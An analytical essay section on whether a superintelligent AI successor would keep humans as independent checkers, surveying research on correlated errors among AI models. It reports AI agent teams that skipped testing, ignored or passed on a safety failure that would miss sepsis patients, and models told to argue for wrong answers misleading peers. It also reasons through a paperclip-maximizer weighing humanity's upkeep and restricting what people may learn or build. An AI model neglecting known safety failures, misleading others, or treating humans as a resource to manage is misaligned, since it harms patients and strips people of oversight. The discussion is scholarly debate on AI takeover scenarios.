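A successor that wanted an outside opinion could build a different kind of mind altogether instead of imitating people. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant, for the sake of argument, that diverse perspectives help even a superintelligence, but they think it would get much more variety, for much less energy, from AI minds that it had designed to differ from one another. They say an AI would keep humanity only if people were the best way for it to get something it wants.

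The point predates their book. In a 2012 online discussion, one person suggested that superintelligences would preserve people to study them as a clue to what aliens might be like. Another replied that AIs could be much more diverse than people, so they would offer more to study.

A superior mind could probably build checkers that differ from each other more than people do, because all people have much the same brain and evolutionary history, and a designer of AI could vary both. But variety is easy to get and isn't enough by itself. A machine that answers at random is unlike any other mind, yet it is useless as a check. A superior mind needs checkers that are good at the task and make different mistakes.

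### Which substitutes would share its faults?

The table ranks the main substitutes for people, starting with those most likely to share the successor's faults.

| Substitute | Faults it would probably share | Faults it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the successor | Everything built in | Random slips |
| Relatives that learned from similar data | Most errors in the data and the training method | Some accidents of training |
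| AI from unrelated developers | Errors in the text and methods that all developers use | The successor's own accidents, such as a flipped sign |
| Systems that learned separately from different data | Errors that come from a common design | Errors in the successor's data |
| Deliberately contrasting designs | Whatever the designer didn't think to vary | Whatever the designer did vary |
| Proof-checking software | Mistakes in the statement to be proved | Mistakes in the proof |

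At present, using AI models from different companies does little to make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

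### Copies as checkers

Copies of a mind can correct its random slips, but it may make few of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models review them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71. Running the same models three times turned up no additional errors.

Models also judge their own mistakes more leniently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on solving problems and judging solutions. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family (a set of related models, usually from one developer) and least when a model checked itself. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Stronger models were worse at checking themselves but better at checking other families. Leniency doesn't explain all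 of this, because strong models often check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer mistakes for a second check to find. But *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that each of six models was more likely to accept a wrong answer to a question about medical images if it had produced that answer itself.

A team of copies can even do worse than one copy alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. On average, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when nine copies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview shared the work than when a single agent wrote the program.

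Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program or discover that it would miss sick patients, and those that did discover it more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. These differences accounted for most of the gap. Making one agent responsible for safety and giving everyone a written safety standard reliably helped, but having the agents review each other's work did not. The gap varied widely between tasks. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse than a single agent.

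Every team in the experiment consisted of copies of one model, so mixed teams might behave differently. But giving one copy clear responsibility for safety was enough to fix the problem, which weakens the hope that a successor would need human checkers.

Debate among copies has done no better. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model discuss hard questions in mathematics and science. The copies processed 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as when each reconsidered its answer alone, and they were no more accurate. They often dropped correct answers and adopted the majority's.

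### Groups of different models

Different models used together catch more errors than one model alone. In Litvak's test, general-purpose models from three companies together caught 91 of the 100 errors, 20 more than the best of them caught alone. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and found a smaller gain, from 71.6% for the best model to 83.3% for six models together. Neither figure counts false alarms, which also accumulate as reviewers are added. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that, with small models, two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

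It is often hard to tell whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, which may simply be a better reviewer.

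On some tasks, mixing different models doesn't help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 4,928 mixtures of small models on rough numerical estimates, and none was significantly better than the best team of copies of a single model. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, so by Kish's formula 30 different models were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

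The correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs had predicted only about 2%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of questions, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

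A new kind of checker would be most valuable on the questions that every existing one gets wrong. People are unlikely to solve mathematics problems that 67 models failed to solve, but they may do better at finding the errors in Litvak's study. All the systems, including two commercial reviewing tools, missed the same seven errors, which were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this, although the study didn't test any human reviewers.

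The best support for Yudkowsky and Soares comes from research that chose models for their differences. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of contrasting models with other groups that were equally capable. When each group decided by majority vote, the contrasting groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. Their error rate was 3.2 instead of 4.6 per hundred questions on one test, and 9.0 instead of 9.9 on another. These gains are modest, but the researchers could choose only from existing models, most of which learned from similar text, while a successor could design models to differ from the start.

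It would then have to make good use of the contrasting opinions, which current AI teams struggle to do. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell 6% to 41% short of what their expert could do, even when they knew which member was the expert, because they compromised. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that debate reduced the variety of ideas even among models from different families. To keep their opinions independent, a successor would therefore have to keep its AI checkers apart, just as it would have to avoid influencing people.

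### Proofs that need no judge

Proof-checking software verifies proofs without relying on anyone's judgment. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone who doubts the proof can run the checker, and a human expert's opinion of its validity adds nothing, even if an AI wrote the proof.

Proof-checking software can't judge whether a statement is worth proving. If a superior AI mind proved two theorems about idealized fluids, the software could confirm both proofs, but deciding which theorem is more useful for understanding real fluids would take judgment.

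Most of a successor's decisions would involve questions that proof alone can't settle. No proof can establish that a town's water is safe unless someone has measured the right things, or that a bridge should go through the middle of a village. A successor could prove that a plan meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the successor should want. Lu and colleagues found a milder form of this divide when they tested their 37 models. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where confirming an answer is much quicker than finding it. It helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes about as much knowledge as giving it.

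### A checker chosen by the one it checks

The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that the successor would have to decide which of its new minds were good checkers. If its idea of good judgment were faulty, it would favour minds with the same fault.

Suppose a successor has one false belief and creates 1,000 candidate checkers, half of which happen to share it. It tests them on 1,000 questions and marks their answers against its own, ten of which are wrong because of the false belief. On the other 990 questions, each candidate makes mistakes 1% of the time. By the successor's marking, candidates who share the belief get about ten questions wrong, and those who don't get about twenty wrong. If the successor keeps the best 100, it will almost certainly keep only candidates who share the belief and reject all 500 who could have corrected it.

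A stricter test would make this worse, because it would separate the two groups more reliably. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) similarly argues that the justification is circular when language models judge the output of language models, and that neither a better model nor a better-calibrated judge can fix that.

People existed before the successor and did not come from any such selection, so its faults did not shape them. But it would still decide which people to consult and whether to believe them. If it gave people the same test, it would dismiss the ones who could correct it, just as it dismissed the 500 candidates. People may also share some of its faults because its ancestors learned from them.

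The rejoinder is a good argument against choosing checkers by how often they agree with the successor, but a much weaker argument for choosing people, because there could be other checkers that the successor didn't select either.

### Checkers that need not be human

The successor could introduce random variation by setting a low pass mark and choosing by lot among the candidates who pass. In the example, if it accepted everyone with fewer than 40 errors, nearly all 1,000 would pass, and about half of its checkers would lack the false belief. But it would also admit some bad checkers and get more false alarms. And it can randomize only the things it thinks of varying. If every candidate relied on the instruments that failed to detect the gas in the town's water, randomly varying their reasoning would not reveal the gas.

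Another option is an AI lineage that developed separately. The Edge essay *Another Kind Of Diversity* proposes putting some AIs in places such as the moon or ocean trenches, where they would educate themselves without human guidance or contact and develop their own concepts. A successor could also leave AIs to develop this way, without grading their answers, though it would still have chosen their starting design.

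An independent mind may have its own aims, however. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a Llama model debate hard mathematics problems. When a copy changed its answer after the first round, the new answer was wrong 89% of the time. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this to 35%, perhaps because the replacement was better at mathematics. When the researchers told the replacement to argue for a wrong answer, the figure was 90%. A successor would have more to fear from an equally clever AI with its own aims than from people, because the AI could mislead it more easily.

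Preserved older systems are probably the strongest alternative to people as checkers. A version from before the sign flipped would not have that fault, and the successor could not have used its faulty test to choose a version that predates the test. In storage, the older version would need almost no upkeep and would not pick up the successor's opinions. It could also be much more accurate than a person. If older systems were right 95% of the time and made independent errors, each would have a log-odds weight of 2.9, so two could outvote the 99% accurate successor, compared with six of the 70% accurate people.

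Evidence on whether weaker systems can check stronger ones is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of weaker, openly available ones, but adding the weaker models to a panel slightly lowered its accuracy. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in stronger models' answers to difficult mathematics problems. People would have at least as much difficulty checking a superior mind's work, and probably more.

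Older systems would still share any fault that predates them. People could do better than all of these substitutes only at catching a fault that every AI lineage has and people lack. Errors copied from human writing don't qualify. A better candidate is ignorance of something people learn by living in the world but no AI learns from its data or instruments, like whatever made a person suspicious of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes when all four models accepted it. But a successor that knew of such a gap could try to fill it, perhaps by giving some of its AIs bodies and a childhood.

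### When would people be worth their upkeep?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't give figures for their claim that AI minds would use less energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. One high-end AI chip can draw 700 or more, but AI works much faster. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for about 30 cents, which would buy at most three kilowatt-hours of electricity at ten cents each. A person who spent five hours on the same paper would use about half a kilowatt-hour as food, or about 12 counting their share of all the energy humanity uses. So AI already seems to need less energy than a person in a modern society, though perhaps not less than their body alone. A successor could presumably make its checkers far more efficient.

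But people can be worth keeping as checkers even if others are better or use fewer resources. A successor could support many kinds of checker, and each is worth adding if it catches enough errors that the others miss. Adding more of the same kind soon adds little. With a correlation of 0.42 between AI judges, even a very large panel is no more useful than about 2.4 independent judges. Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that people be the best option is therefore too strict, unless it means only that the successor has no better use for the resources people need.

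Suppose the successor wants paperclips, and every ton of matter makes the same number of them. By Turchin's estimate, housing humanity would use less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter, so keeping people is worthwhile if they raise the expected number of paperclips by about that fraction. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the successor has a ruinous fault that all its AI checkers share. If people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing the fault and persuading the successor in time, they would have a one-in-a-billion chance overall of saving it from ruin. That chance would be worth at least 100 times the matter used to house them.

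The same arithmetic can also be an argument against keeping people as checkers. If people had a one-in-100-million chance of ruining the successor's plans, perhaps by building a rival AI or talking the successor out of something essential, the expected loss would be ten times the expected gain. People would be worth keeping as checkers only if they were more likely to save the successor from a fault that every other checker missed than to do it comparable harm. Nobody knows how to estimate either probability. The successor could make people less dangerous by restricting what they can learn and build, but without their own science and instruments, people would also be much less likely to notice its mistakes.
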